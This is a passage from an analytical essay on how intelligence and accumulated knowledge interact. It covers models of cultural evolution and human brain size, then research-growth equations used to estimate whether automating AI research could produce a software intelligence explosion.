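The returns to intelligence depend on which term it improves. With f = 0.95, a = 0.04 and i = 1, the stock of knowledge has a ceiling of 100. If smarter minds double i, the ceiling rises to 200. If they halve forgetting, raising f to 0.975, the ceiling disappears and the stock grows by 1.5% a generation, but further improvements in retention can't raise growth above 4%. If they instead double a to 0.08, the stock grows by 3% a generation, and doubling a again raises that to 11%. Greater capability can therefore bring repeated gains through a, as long as useful discoveries remain, but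 only a one-time gain through f.

The model is also a reason to be cautious about using human evolution to estimate the returns to intelligence. When a population is just below the threshold, a slight improvement replaces a fixed ceiling on its knowledge with endless growth. If our ancestors' brains improved while they were near that point, the eventual effect would have been huge, but the same improvement would have achieved much less earlier or later. A second improvement could still be valuable, but we cannot infer its value from the effect of the first.

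There is good reason to expect i to be small, because the number of possible sequences of actions grows exponentially with their length (Planer and Tennie, 2025, *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, a review of a book on animal and human learning). An animal with ten possible actions may need 1,000 attempts to find one useful sequence of three. If another animal shows it the first two steps, ten attempts are enough.

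Foresight also helps. A mind that could see that half of the actions were pointless at every step would need at most 125 attempts to find the three-step sequence. For a six-step sequence it would need at most 15,625 instead of a million, so its advantage grows from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64. But a population that finds one step at a time and passes each on needs only sixty attempts to find all six steps, without any foresight. This works only if each step is useful by itself, because otherwise nobody has a reason to keep it. Cognitive capability probably matters most when somebody has to work out several steps before any of them is useful.

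### Can better copying produce exponential growth?

With a = 0, knowledge grows by only a constant amount each generation, even if retention is perfect. Historical records, however, show exponential growth in the numbers of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries. Using their own models, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) found in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* that transmission alone cannot produce such growth and that culture must also make people more creative. In the minimal model, this means that a has to be above zero.

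Some models leave this feedback out. In *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing*, which models early human hunters, culture decays at a constant rate while random innovations replenish it in proportion to population density. At a constant density, culture fluctuates around a fixed level. It can keep rising only if the population becomes denser.

Lewis and Laland call fidelity the key to cumulative culture, and Enquist and colleagues give creativity a major role, but their results are compatible. Lewis and Laland never set the rates of combination or modification to zero, so every population they simulated could already build on what it knew, and loss made the biggest difference among those populations. Enquist and colleagues asked what happens when a population can't build on what it knows.

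They suggest that individual creativity increased first, because natural selection can't favour an ability to copy when there is nothing worth copying. If so, what one mind could work out alone mattered a great deal at the beginning, even if copying later became more important. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests something somewhat different, because in its model accurate copying evolves when individual learning is costly and infrequent. Both could be right if early humans made discoveries that were worth having but hard to repeat. The starting point matters in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, whose simulations require a fidelity above 85% if social learning is already widespread, but nearly 100% if most individuals begin by learning alone.

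These thresholds can't be compared directly with each other or with f, since each measures something different. The models all imply that a threshold exists, but they give no usable estimate of how far past it modern humans are.

### Population size

In 2004, Joseph Henrich published a model in which the threshold is a number of people. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, describes it before modifying it. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary with a spread of β, and a lucky few are better than the original. From one generation to the next, the average skill changes by

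Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where z is average skill, N is the number of people and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The first term is what learners lose by copying imperfectly. The second is what they gain by copying the best of N people, and it grows with N because the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one.

With Mesoudi's values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, a population of 100 gains about 0.06 units of skill per generation, and any population below 31 loses skill. The minimum population needed to avoid this loss rises to about 1,700 if the task is twice as hard to copy (α = 0.4) and to about 91,000 if it is three times as hard (α = 0.6). A society can therefore improve its simple tools while forgetting how to make its complicated ones. Henrich used the model to explain the loss of complex tools in prehistoric Tasmania.

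The equation also lets us compare the effect of better learning with the effect of a larger population. Doubling the population adds 0.035 to each generation's progress, however large the population already is. Halving learners' systematic error, from α = 0.2 to α = 0.1, would add 0.1, as much as making the population more than seven times as large. In a large society, a modest improvement in learning can therefore increase progress more than the addition of a very large number of people.

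But more accurate copying does not always help in this model. If better learners halve both α and β, the minimum population is still 31 and progress is half as fast. If they copy perfectly, both terms are zero and skill never improves, because lucky variation in copying is the only source of new ideas. In the minimal model, perfect retention doesn't stop progress because discovery has its own term. Henrich's model may suit crafts that improve by accident, but it probably understates how much capable minds add by experimenting deliberately.

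The effect of population size depends on how well learners can identify the best person to copy. If they choose at random, the ln N term disappears. At Mesoudi's values, skill then falls by about 0.17 a generation, whatever the population size. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* points out that assuming perfect choice was cautious for Henrich's purpose of explaining losses. If skills decline even when everyone copies the best person, they will decline faster when people choose badly. When the model is used to explain gains, the same assumption probably exaggerates the benefit of a larger population.

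The distribution of skill also matters. Henrich assumes that exceptionally good copies are fairly common, so the best of 10,000 people is twice as far above the average as the best of 100. If skill follows a bell curve instead, the best of 10,000 is only about one and a half times as far above the average as the best of 100.

Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, changed the definition of complexity to one proposed by Herbert Simon, an early researcher in AI and economics, and found that population size then played a much more limited role. They add that the available evidence is not enough to tell which definition is right. Laboratory experiments offer some support for both kinds of model. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, chains of participants who pass on and improve paper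 aeroplanes or baskets are more likely to make progress when they can use teaching or language, and larger or partially connected groups also do better.

### When there is too much to learn

In Henrich's equation, a population above the threshold improves by the same amount every generation, without end. Mesoudi objects that advanced knowledge takes longer to learn than simple knowledge and gives more opportunities for mistakes. He therefore makes the loss proportional to the skill people have accumulated.

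This one change replaces endless growth with a ceiling. With the same values as before, average skill stops rising at about 1.3 units in a population of 100, and at only about 2.4 units in a population of 10,000. The modified equation is the minimal model with f = 0.8 and a = 0, since each generation loses a fifth of what it inherits and adds a fixed amount.

In Mesoudi's second model, each individual has a limited amount of effort to use over a lifetime. Individuals first learn existing skills in a fixed order, and can invent the next skill only if they have effort left over. In the main runs, each individual has 1,000 units of effort, copying a skill takes 5 and each attempt at inventing one takes 10. Copying 200 skills would use all 1,000 units and leave none for invention, so progress stops at around that point.

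Mathematics gives the assumption some support. British schoolchildren learn arithmetic, algebra and calculus in roughly the order people discovered them, and Mesoudi found that even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. He also cites evidence that the peak age for a major discovery or invention rose from about 32 to 38 during the twentieth century.

In the model, doubling how much people can learn in a lifetime roughly doubles the ceiling on knowledge, and halving the effort of copying has a similar effect. Population growth stops helping above about 100 people when learners choose the best version of each skill separately, and above about 1,000 when they copy everything from the single most successful person. A larger population is more likely to find the best version of each skill, but it does not give anyone more time to learn. A society at the ceiling would therefore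 gain far more from minds that learned faster than from more minds of the same kind.

Greater inventiveness, by contrast, can even do harm. When invention is easy, one person may add several skills in a lifetime, including some poor ones. If the next generation copies everything the most successful person knew, it copies the poor skills too. Later skills depend on these poor ones, which nobody in the model can replace. In some of these runs, making invention easier lowered the population's final level. Real scientists do revise old mistakes, so the harm would probably be smaller outside the model, and Mesoudi suggests that future versions let later generations correct earlier ones.

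Mesoudi also ran a version in which knowledge makes learning and invention easier, as printing or a new laboratory method might. Knowledge then grows slowly at first, accelerates sharply and levels off. It still reaches a ceiling because Mesoudi never lets the effort a skill requires fall below one unit. Without that minimum, learning would eventually take no effort and knowledge would grow forever. The S-shaped curve resembles the growth of some scientific fields, but the model can't show that real knowledge has a ceiling, since that depends on how easy learning can become.

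The ceiling also depends on the assumption that knowledge is a single sequence that everyone must learn from the beginning. Mesoudi acknowledges that real knowledge has many branches. If ten groups each specialise in a different branch, the population can hold roughly ten times as much as one person can learn, and adding people helps again because they can open new branches. The limit of a single lifetime then applies to the depth of each branch and to any discovery that requires one person to understand several branches.

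## Does a larger store of knowledge make a more capable mind worth more?

In Mesoudi's model, the ceiling on knowledge depends on how much one person can learn in a lifetime, and that amount is fixed. But brains can grow or shrink over evolutionary time, and which change natural selection favors depends partly on how much there is to learn.

Suppose a mind can hold 100 units of knowledge and gets all of them from other people. A larger brain could hold 150, but running the extra tissue would cancel out the benefit of 10 units.

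| Society knows | Smaller mind holds | Larger mind holds | Gain, less running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | −10 |
| 120 | 100 | 120 | +10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 150 | +40 |

The returns to cognitive capability depend on the knowledge stock as well as on the mind. If society knows 1,000 units, the larger mind is well worth the extra food it needs, but if society knows only 50, that food is wasted because the smaller mind can already hold them all. Once society knows 150 units, more knowledge makes still larger minds worth having, but it doesn't add to the value of this particular enlargement unless learners can pick out the most useful units.

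The example leaves out individual learning. A brain that can fill its spare capacity by trial and error is useful even when others have nothing to teach it. If larger brains also discover and retain more, they add to the knowledge that makes larger brains worth having, so brain size and knowledge can each increase the other.

### The startup problem

This loop is hard to start. Natural selection can't favour a brain that is good at copying while there is little worth copying. But if nobody copies, each discovery is lost when its discoverer dies, so little knowledge accumulates.

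In his interview *Joseph Henrich*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the anthropologist how our ancestors got past this startup problem. Henrich thinks several circumstances came together two or three million years ago. Our ancestors already had fairly large brains, as well as hands that could use tools. They may also have lived in large groups on the savannah to defend against predators. Henrich suggests groups of a few hundred, though nobody is sure. A large group helps when useful knowledge is rare. If one animal in a hundred knows something worth copying, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of including one, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance.

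The climate also began to fluctuate more. Learning from others works best when the environment changes at an intermediate rate. If it changes slowly, genes can encode the right behaviour, and if it changes very fast, the previous generation's knowledge is out of date and each animal does better to learn for itself. Henrich's list is plausible, but it explains only one lineage's success, and there is no other lineage to test it on.

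### The Cultural Brain Hypothesis

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Michael Muthukrishna, Michael Doebeli, Maciej Chudek and Henrich simulated the loop. Each run begins with 50 groups of ten individuals, who have small brains and no knowledge. It lasts 200,000 generations, or roughly the five to six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

In the model, individuals inherit their parent's brain size and learning habits, with occasional mutations. They first learn either from the parent or by themselves. Some then learn a second time, alone or from other adults in the group, which represents a longer childhood. One in ten moves to another group. Finally, each individual either dies or survives to reproduce. Knowledge lowers the risk of death and lets a group support more members. Brain size limits how much an individual can know, but a larger brain also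 raises the risk of death. An individual with no knowledge has a 25% risk of death with a brain of size 50 and is certain to die with one of size 100.

Muthukrishna and colleagues varied how accurately knowledge is passed on, how well individuals learn alone, how much knowledge helps survival, and how many more offspring the most knowledgeable individuals have than the rest. Most settings produced animals that learn mainly by themselves. Few produced a cumulative culture, which they define as one where an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the average level of knowledge alone.

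Besides very accurate copying, cumulative culture required individuals who were good, but not excellent, at learning alone, because poor lone learners produced little worth copying and excellent ones did better on their own than by copying. Knowledge also had to improve survival enough to offset the brain's demands. Finally, knowledgeable individuals had to have only slightly more offspring than others. When they had many more, large-brained lone learners took over quickly. This left too little variation for a switch to social learning, and the population often died out. On a scale from 0 to 1 for this reproductive advantage, cumulative culture emerged significantly more often at 0.01 than at 0 or 0.05.

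The conditions may be broader than they look. The model is designed to put social learners at a disadvantage by having some of them miss the second round of learning, and the paper acknowledges that this may exaggerate the results.

Some runs began with only social learners. Lone learners soon replaced them because there was nothing to copy, and social learning recovered only after the lone learners had built up some knowledge. In this model, capable individuals have to come first. Brains then shrink while social learners are taking over, because copying knowledge takes less brainpower than working it out. Brains start growing again once social learners are the majority. Knowledge therefore replaces individual capability for a while and later makes more capability worth having. A species that lost its knowledge or copied it less accurately would evolve smaller brains.

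Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, reached a similar result with a separate simulation. They found a runaway loop plausible in a social species that occasionally invents useful but mentally demanding behaviours, and more likely when some behaviours benefit the individual and others benefit the group. The two simulations together are stronger evidence than either alone, but both assume that useful behaviour takes brainpower to learn.

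### Comparison with living primates

Muthukrishna and colleagues treated the end state of each run as a species and compared the correlations among these species with those biologists had already measured in primates. The simulated figures are for species that rely mainly on social learning.

| Correlation between | Simulated species | Living primates |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
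| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | 0.69 (0.36 allowing for shared ancestry) |
| Brain size and juvenile period | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Group size and juvenile period | 0.22 | 0.57 |

All four have the right sign, and the modellers did not tune their settings to achieve this. But the success is weaker than four matches out of four would suggest, because the first two rows are almost the same test. Field studies count how often observers see animals learn from each other. To imitate this, the modellers multiplied each species' tendency to learn socially by its group size, and the resulting measure has a correlation of 0.98 with group size.

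The simulation matches the primate data poorly on the length of the juvenile period. In the simulation, larger brains go with longer childhoods only if the comparison includes species that depend almost entirely on social learning, as humans do. Among species that depend on it moderately, which the paper takes to include chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, the correlation is close to zero. But the correlation is strong in the primate data, so something other than the model's mechanism is probably lengthening primate childhoods.

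A better test of the model is its prediction that brain size and group size are less closely related in animals that mostly learn alone. The simulated correlation for those species is 0.42. Biologists have found a strong relationship in primates but not in carnivores or hoofed mammals, which show less social learning. This favours the model over the older idea that brains grew to keep track of relationships in large groups, because that idea does not clearly explain why carnivores differ.

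### Early death and long childhoods

An animal with a large brain also has to live long enough to use what it learns. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Patel asked the researcher Shulman why other social animals had not followed the human path. Part of Shulman's answer is that most animals die too soon.

Suppose a small animal has a 50% chance of dying every three months. If it spends thirty months learning, it has to survive ten of these periods, and only 1 animal in 1,024 does. If it spends three months learning, half survive, so the longer education cuts the number of survivors by a factor of 512. To be worthwhile, the extra learning would have to make each survivor more than 500 times as successful at reproducing, which greater skill at finding seeds is unlikely to do. If the animal instead had a 50% chance of dying every thirty years, only about 6% would die during the same thirty months.

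Shulman describes humans as having entered a self-reinforcing niche, in which language and technology give a child far more to learn each year, and hunting and fire supply the energy for a large brain. Henrich's figures for hunter-gatherers show how long this learning takes. Men reach their physical peak in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40, and an 18-year-old does not yet catch enough to feed himself. A larger stock of knowledge therefore makes both a large brain and a long life more valuable.

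Shulman also explains why human brains did not keep growing. Brain size varies among people with a standard deviation of about 10%, and its correlation with cognitive ability is 0.25 to 0.3. Shulman estimated that doubling the brain would add eight standard deviations of size, and so two of ability. Doubling actually adds ten standard deviations of size, which would add 2.5 of ability at a correlation of 0.25.

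Even the corrected figure is unreliable. Few people's brains differ from the average by more than 30%, so the relationship may not hold for a brain twice the normal size. It may not be wholly causal either, since good childhood nutrition could improve both size and ability. The extra energy a larger brain needs is easier to estimate. Doubling the brain would raise the body's total energy needs by about a fifth, which could be fatal in a famine. Shulman's claim that a larger brain had serious drawbacks is well supported, but nobody knows how large the benefits would have been.

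### What brain growth implies about returns

Yudkowsky infers from the growth of human brains that better mental algorithms raised the marginal returns on brain tissue. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps make light so cheap that people spend more on lighting in total. His inference assumes that natural selection moves energy between organs until an extra unit does about as much good in the brain as in, say, the immune system.

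The return on a larger brain depends on how much better it thinks and how many more surviving offspring better thinking brings. Yudkowsky separates these two factors and remarks that John von Neumann had only one child. A growing stock of knowledge could have raised either factor, by giving a larger brain more to learn or by making what it learned more useful. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, brains grow even though the efficiency of individual learning and the accuracy of copying stay fixed during each simulation run. Brain growth is therefore poor evidence that better algorithms raised the combined return, though it is good evidence that the return was high.

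The same goes for an argument Yudkowsky makes from population genetics. A new mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, which takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. If the benefit of each improvement in thinking had fallen steeply as brains got better, later mutations would rarely have spread and brain evolution would have stalled. But the argument concerns the benefit to reproduction, and a mutation that improves memory slightly could bring a small benefit to an ape with three tools and a large one to a human with three hundred. Sexual selection could have had a similar effect. If everybody wants the cleverest available mate, slightly cleverer individuals have many more children even if their extra cleverness solves no practical problem. Yudkowsky accepts that this would lower estimates of how much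 the improvement was worth for other purposes.

If the returns to intelligence were so high, why did human brains stop growing? One answer is that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, in which case the halt isn't evidence about the value of thinking. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit is so strict, because many people have larger-than-average heads and their mothers survive, and because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

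Whether Neanderthals had larger brains on average than *Homo sapiens* depends on which skulls are in the sample. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a mean of 1,415 ml for Neanderthals overall and 1,567 ml for ten of the "Classic" and late eastern ones, against 1,499 ml for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age. Brains became smaller after that period, so mothers must have been able to give birth to larger-brained children than most do today. Large heads still make births more dangerous, but this looks more like a risk that grows with head size than a fixed limit. Recent human brains seem to be smaller than the largest size that was possible, which suggests that the benefits of extra brain tissue no longer outweighed its drawbacks.

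How easily evolution can improve the brain depends on which other traits are under selection. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and selection removes them fastest from the traits that matter most for survival. Shulman points out that if resistance to malaria saves more lives than slightly better planning does, mutations that damage the brain will persist while selection favors resistance. The evolution of larger brains could therefore stop while an epidemic spreads, even if a better brain could achieve just as much as before.

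Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found that brains grew between about 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, changed little for the next 800,000 years, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. This is less regular than the steady or slightly accelerating growth that Yudkowsky sees in the fossil record. A feedback loop that only got stronger would not pause for 800,000 years, so either the returns to a larger brain rose and fell or something else held growth back.

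### Can knowledge replace capability?

Knowledge can also make individual capability less necessary. Suppose the society that knows 1,000 units divides them among ten trades. A mind that holds 100 units is now enough for any one trade, and room for another 50 has lost much of its value. Henrich thinks something like this has happened to people since they began to specialise and exchange what they make. He compares them to ants, which have smaller brains in species with specialised castes.

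Copying might make understanding less necessary too. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, out of a maximum of about 154, but scores on a test of how the wheel worked stayed at about 4.5 out of 10. In other chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. This did not speed up progress, and students who inherited a theory about only one of the two relevant factors tended to understand the other worse.

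*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by a member of a rival team in Lyon, identifies a problem with the test. For each pair of wheels, students could answer that there was no difference in speed, which was always wrong, so random guessing would be right a third of the time instead of half. The Lyon team removed that option, lengthened the test to 24 questions, and found that understanding rose along with the wheels' speed.

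Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Speeds rose again, and the people who built faster wheels also wrote better explanations of them. Scores on the knowledge test were related to neither wheel speed nor the quality of the explanations, apparently because participants had practised building wheels and the test involved comparing them. The original claim that understanding did not improve now looks doubtful, although people still got close to the best wheel without fully understanding it. But learners "do not tinker at random", as Olivier Morin, a researcher outside the project, observed in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*.

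None of these experiments compared more capable students with less capable ones, so they can't show how much capability adds when people can copy. The wheel was also an easy case, because each adjustment had an immediate result and the problem stayed the same from one student to the next. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that understanding is most useful when conditions change and a learner has to adapt a technique. For example, South American peoples developed a long procedure that removes the cyanide from cassava, and they followed it without knowing what each step did. Henrich told Patel that when cassava reached Africa, people there ate it badly processed and developed goitre. Anyone who understood the reason for the procedure could have warned them.

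In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and that a child who grew up without other people would be little more capable than an animal. Yudkowsky replied the same year that humans solve a much wider range of problems than other animals do, which is why only humans have walked on the Moon. The two points are compatible, because a mind needs both knowledge to learn and the capacity to learn it. Chollet gives a good reason to think that a brain needs a civilisation, but his argument doesn't show how much a better brain would achieve in a civilisation that already exists.

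### Have human brains been shrinking?

If knowledge has been replacing capability, human skulls might have become smaller. Henrich told Patel that human brains have been shrinking for 10,000 years and that "we've actually been getting dumber". *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss at 100 to 150 ml, or about 10%.

Researchers disagree about what caused the decline in human brain size, and some doubt that it happened. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* notes that bodies became smaller over the same period, but according to *Shrunken Social Brains?*, brains shrank more than smaller bodies would explain. In 2022, the anthropologists Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined a widely reported estimate that dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago, and found no such decline. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* tests a model of brain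 evolution that produces a late decrease, but of only about 20 grams, starting about 180,000 years ago.

Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that the brain shrinkage in their simulations may help explain the shrinkage in humans. The timing fits poorly, because simulated brains shrink while a species first comes to depend on social learning, and humans had depended on it for a very long time before farming. Henrich's explanation from specialisation fits the dates better, since farming societies could support more specialists.

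Even if the whole decline in brain size is real, it is weak evidence that people became less capable. Henrich himself gives the correlation between brain size and IQ as 0.24. The decline is about one standard deviation, so it would predict a fall of less than four IQ points, and only if the relationship were entirely causal and had stayed the same for 10,000 years. A modest improvement in how brains work could have offset that fall.

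### Evidence from ancient DNA

Ancient DNA could reveal such an improvement without relying on skull size. Patel asked Henrich about a result from the Harvard geneticist David Reich's laboratory, which Patel described as evidence that natural selection had favoured greater intelligence in Europe over the last 10,000 years. The method uses polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with a trait in people alive today. If later skeletons have higher scores than ancient ones by more than chance and migration can explain, selection has probably favoured the variants that raise the score.

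Henrich objected that the score was for education, and that there were no schools 8,000 years ago. People do well at school partly because they persist and can sit still. He thought the laboratory had probably used a score for IQ as well, but he doesn't regard IQ as a measure of general ability. Average IQ scores rose so much during the twentieth century that people in 1900 would score about 70 on today's scale. Henrich takes this to mean that the tests measure skills suited to modern institutions. The herders he studies in northern Namibia have more use for a good sense of direction than for those skills.

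Henrich is right that a score based on modern schooling can't measure how well a Stone Age farmer solved problems. But an apprentice also needs patience and attention to learn a long craft, and these traits affect how much one mind can learn, which is part of cognitive capability as defined here. If selection favoured such traits while brains were no longer growing, the growing stock of knowledge may still have given better learners an advantage. The variants could also have spread for unrelated reasons, such as effects on health or fertility, and an education score would look the same in either case.

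## How do models of automated AI research represent accumulated knowledge?

Economists who model AI research usually represent everything researchers have learned as a single number, the level of technology. Most take their equation from Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. In his equation, existing technology affects how fast researchers find new ideas, but nobody spends time learning what others have found. Leaving out learning time may do little harm in a model of human research, where people learn at much the same speed in every generation, but it is a bigger omission in a model of AI.

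### The research equation

The equation is

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers lose by working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology takes a team of fixed size about 41% longer than the last. Steady growth therefore requires more and more research effort. Jones suggested that population growth had supplied this effort, since better technology can support more people. Models of the distant past use the same feedback.

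In the minimal model of loss and gain, each generation keeps a share *f* of its knowledge and discovers a further share *a*. Jones's equation in effect sets *f* to 1, so no knowledge is lost, and makes *a* shrink as knowledge grows unless research effort rises to compensate.

### When AI supplies the researchers

An AI company can increase its research effort without hiring anyone. Let A measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A as long as the number of chips stays the same. The equation becomes

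growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates if the returns parameter, r = λ/β, is above 1. If research input grows steadily, technology eventually doubles r times for each doubling of the input.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. The growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1 each time technology doubles, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. All the doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.933) ≈ 15 times as long as the first. If the first took a year, technology would become infinite in about 15 years. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and technology never becomes infinite.

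*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that modellers generally expect the equation to stop matching reality before it reaches infinity. It also notes that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. The paper suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use its AI researchers to make better ones. Leaving out improvements in the researchers' ability is a serious gap for anyone interested in the returns to cognitive capability. An estimate of r measures how much more research a larger workforce gets done, so Tadepalli's objection about first-year students and Alec Radford applies to it directly.

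### Two effects in one exponent

In the research equation, β combines the help that researchers get from existing knowledge with the difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose each doubling of technology multiplies a fixed team's growth rate by 2^t through better tools and divides it by 2^u because the easy discoveries have already been made. Then β is u − t. A β of 0.5 could mean that u is 1 and t is 0.5, or that u is 0.6 and t is 0.1. Both cases produce the same history of research effort and progress, so records of that history alone can't show which is correct.

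They give different forecasts if AI changes only one of the effects. Suppose AI researchers make better use of existing tools, which raises t by a fifth. If t was 0.5, β falls to 0.4 and r rises from 1.2 to 1.5. If t was 0.1, β falls only to 0.48 and r rises only to 1.25. Using existing knowledge better therefore raises r more when that knowledge was already helping researchers more.

The equation has no term for the transmission of knowledge. A discovery raises A as soon as somebody makes it and then helps every researcher equally, including those who have never heard of it. Real researchers spend years learning what is already known, and if that takes longer as knowledge grows, the extra delay raises the β estimated from the data.

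### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the equation) studied this delay in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). The more knowledge a field has accumulated, the more a newcomer has to learn before adding to it. Newcomers can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower subject and work with colleagues who know the rest. Jones found signs of both among American inventors. Each decade, their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years, the size of their teams grew by about 17%, and their likelihood of switching fields fell by about 6%.

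Jones also studied Nobel laureates and famous inventors, and found that those at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at its start. They did not make up for this by producing more in later life. If a scientist retires at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 removes about a fifth of the career. Mesoudi's model has the same mechanism, and learning in it eventually takes up a whole lifetime, but Jones's researchers were still a long way from that point.

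AI could remove much of this burden. A company pays to train a model once, and every copy starts with what the model learned. AI systems have also become much better at reproducing other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on one benchmark of this skill, they went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to roughly the maximum score fifteen months later.

The resulting speedup in research is harder to estimate. If β is 0.5 and the burden of learning accounts for a tenth of it, removing that burden reduces β to 0.45 and raises r from 1.2 to 1.33. The share could be smaller in AI research, a young field in which a good student can reach the frontier within a few years. The numerator of r, λ, may also fall, because copies of one model probably have similar ideas, and ten thousand of them may duplicate each other's work more than ten thousand people would.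 If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.5, r would fall to 1.11.

### Recombining ideas

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) gives a reason to doubt that ideas must run out. Weitzman assumed that people make new ideas by combining pairs of old ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Each successful pair becomes another idea to combine, so the number of possible pairs soon grows faster than any exponential.

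Actual growth in the model is much slower, because finding and developing the good pairs of ideas takes resources, which eventually limit growth. Weitzman concluded that growth may be limited by our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones rather than by a shortage of potential ideas.

In the research equation, this means that good ideas can become harder to find even while the supply of ideas grows rapidly, because people have to search through more bad ones. AI might help with this search. Suppose a person can judge in one minute whether a pair of ideas deserves a test. Judging all 499,500 pairs would take about four years of full-time work, but a thousand AI systems working at the same speed would finish in a little over eight hours. Now suppose that 1% of the pairs deserve a test and that each test occupies a company's computers for a day. The tests would still take nearly fourteen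 years, because the AI systems would have sped up only the judging, which was already the quicker step.

In this example, improving the AI systems' judgement would help more than adding more systems of the same ability. If they could predict the results well enough to test only 0.1% of the pairs without missing any good ones, the tests would take about sixteen months. Better judgement also becomes more valuable as the stock of ideas grows. The usual equation can't represent this, because it includes the number of researchers but not the quality of their judgement.

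### Estimates of r

The best-known estimate comes from Forethought's work on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper, estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives a probability of about 60% that software progress would accelerate, at least at first.

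That acceleration would come after an initial jump. The paper estimates that AI able to automate all of AI research would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The value of r then determines whether the pace rises or falls from there. The range for r is so wide that it covers almost every possibility, as the equation shows if λ stays at 0.6:

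| r | β | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 187% | No limit |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 100% | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 93% | About 15 times the first |
| 3.6 | 0.17 | 74% | About 4 times the first |

The paper bases its estimate on how fast the thinking that goes into AI research has grown and how fast software has improved as a result. It then adjusts for shortages of computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. These adjustments are sensible but depend heavily on judgement.

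Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, surveys ways of estimating the returns to software R&D in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and applies them to several kinds of software. It found that the data are poor, because frequent measurements of both effort and results are rare. Computer chess is an exception, but even there the estimated returns can depend on the units used to measure progress. Chess ratings have risen roughly linearly over the years, but because ratings are logarithmic, the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

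Estimates for AI software itself fall on both sides of 1, according to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay that looks at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The essay argues that the usual measures of research input omit ideas from elsewhere. A count of papers on computer vision leaves out useful work in other fields, and a count of one company's staff leaves out what the company learns from universities and rivals.

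The problem of dividing credit between minds and passed-on knowledge also arises within a single industry. Suppose a company doubles its research effort twice while its software efficiency doubles three times. Its r appears to be 1.5. But if it also used the work of a wider field whose effort doubled four times, the correct figure might be nearer 0.75. In that case, automating the company's own research would bring lower returns than before, because outside ideas would not arrive any faster. The essay recommends experiments designed to measure the returns directly, which seems more promising than further analysis of the same records.

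### Computing power, experiments and organisations

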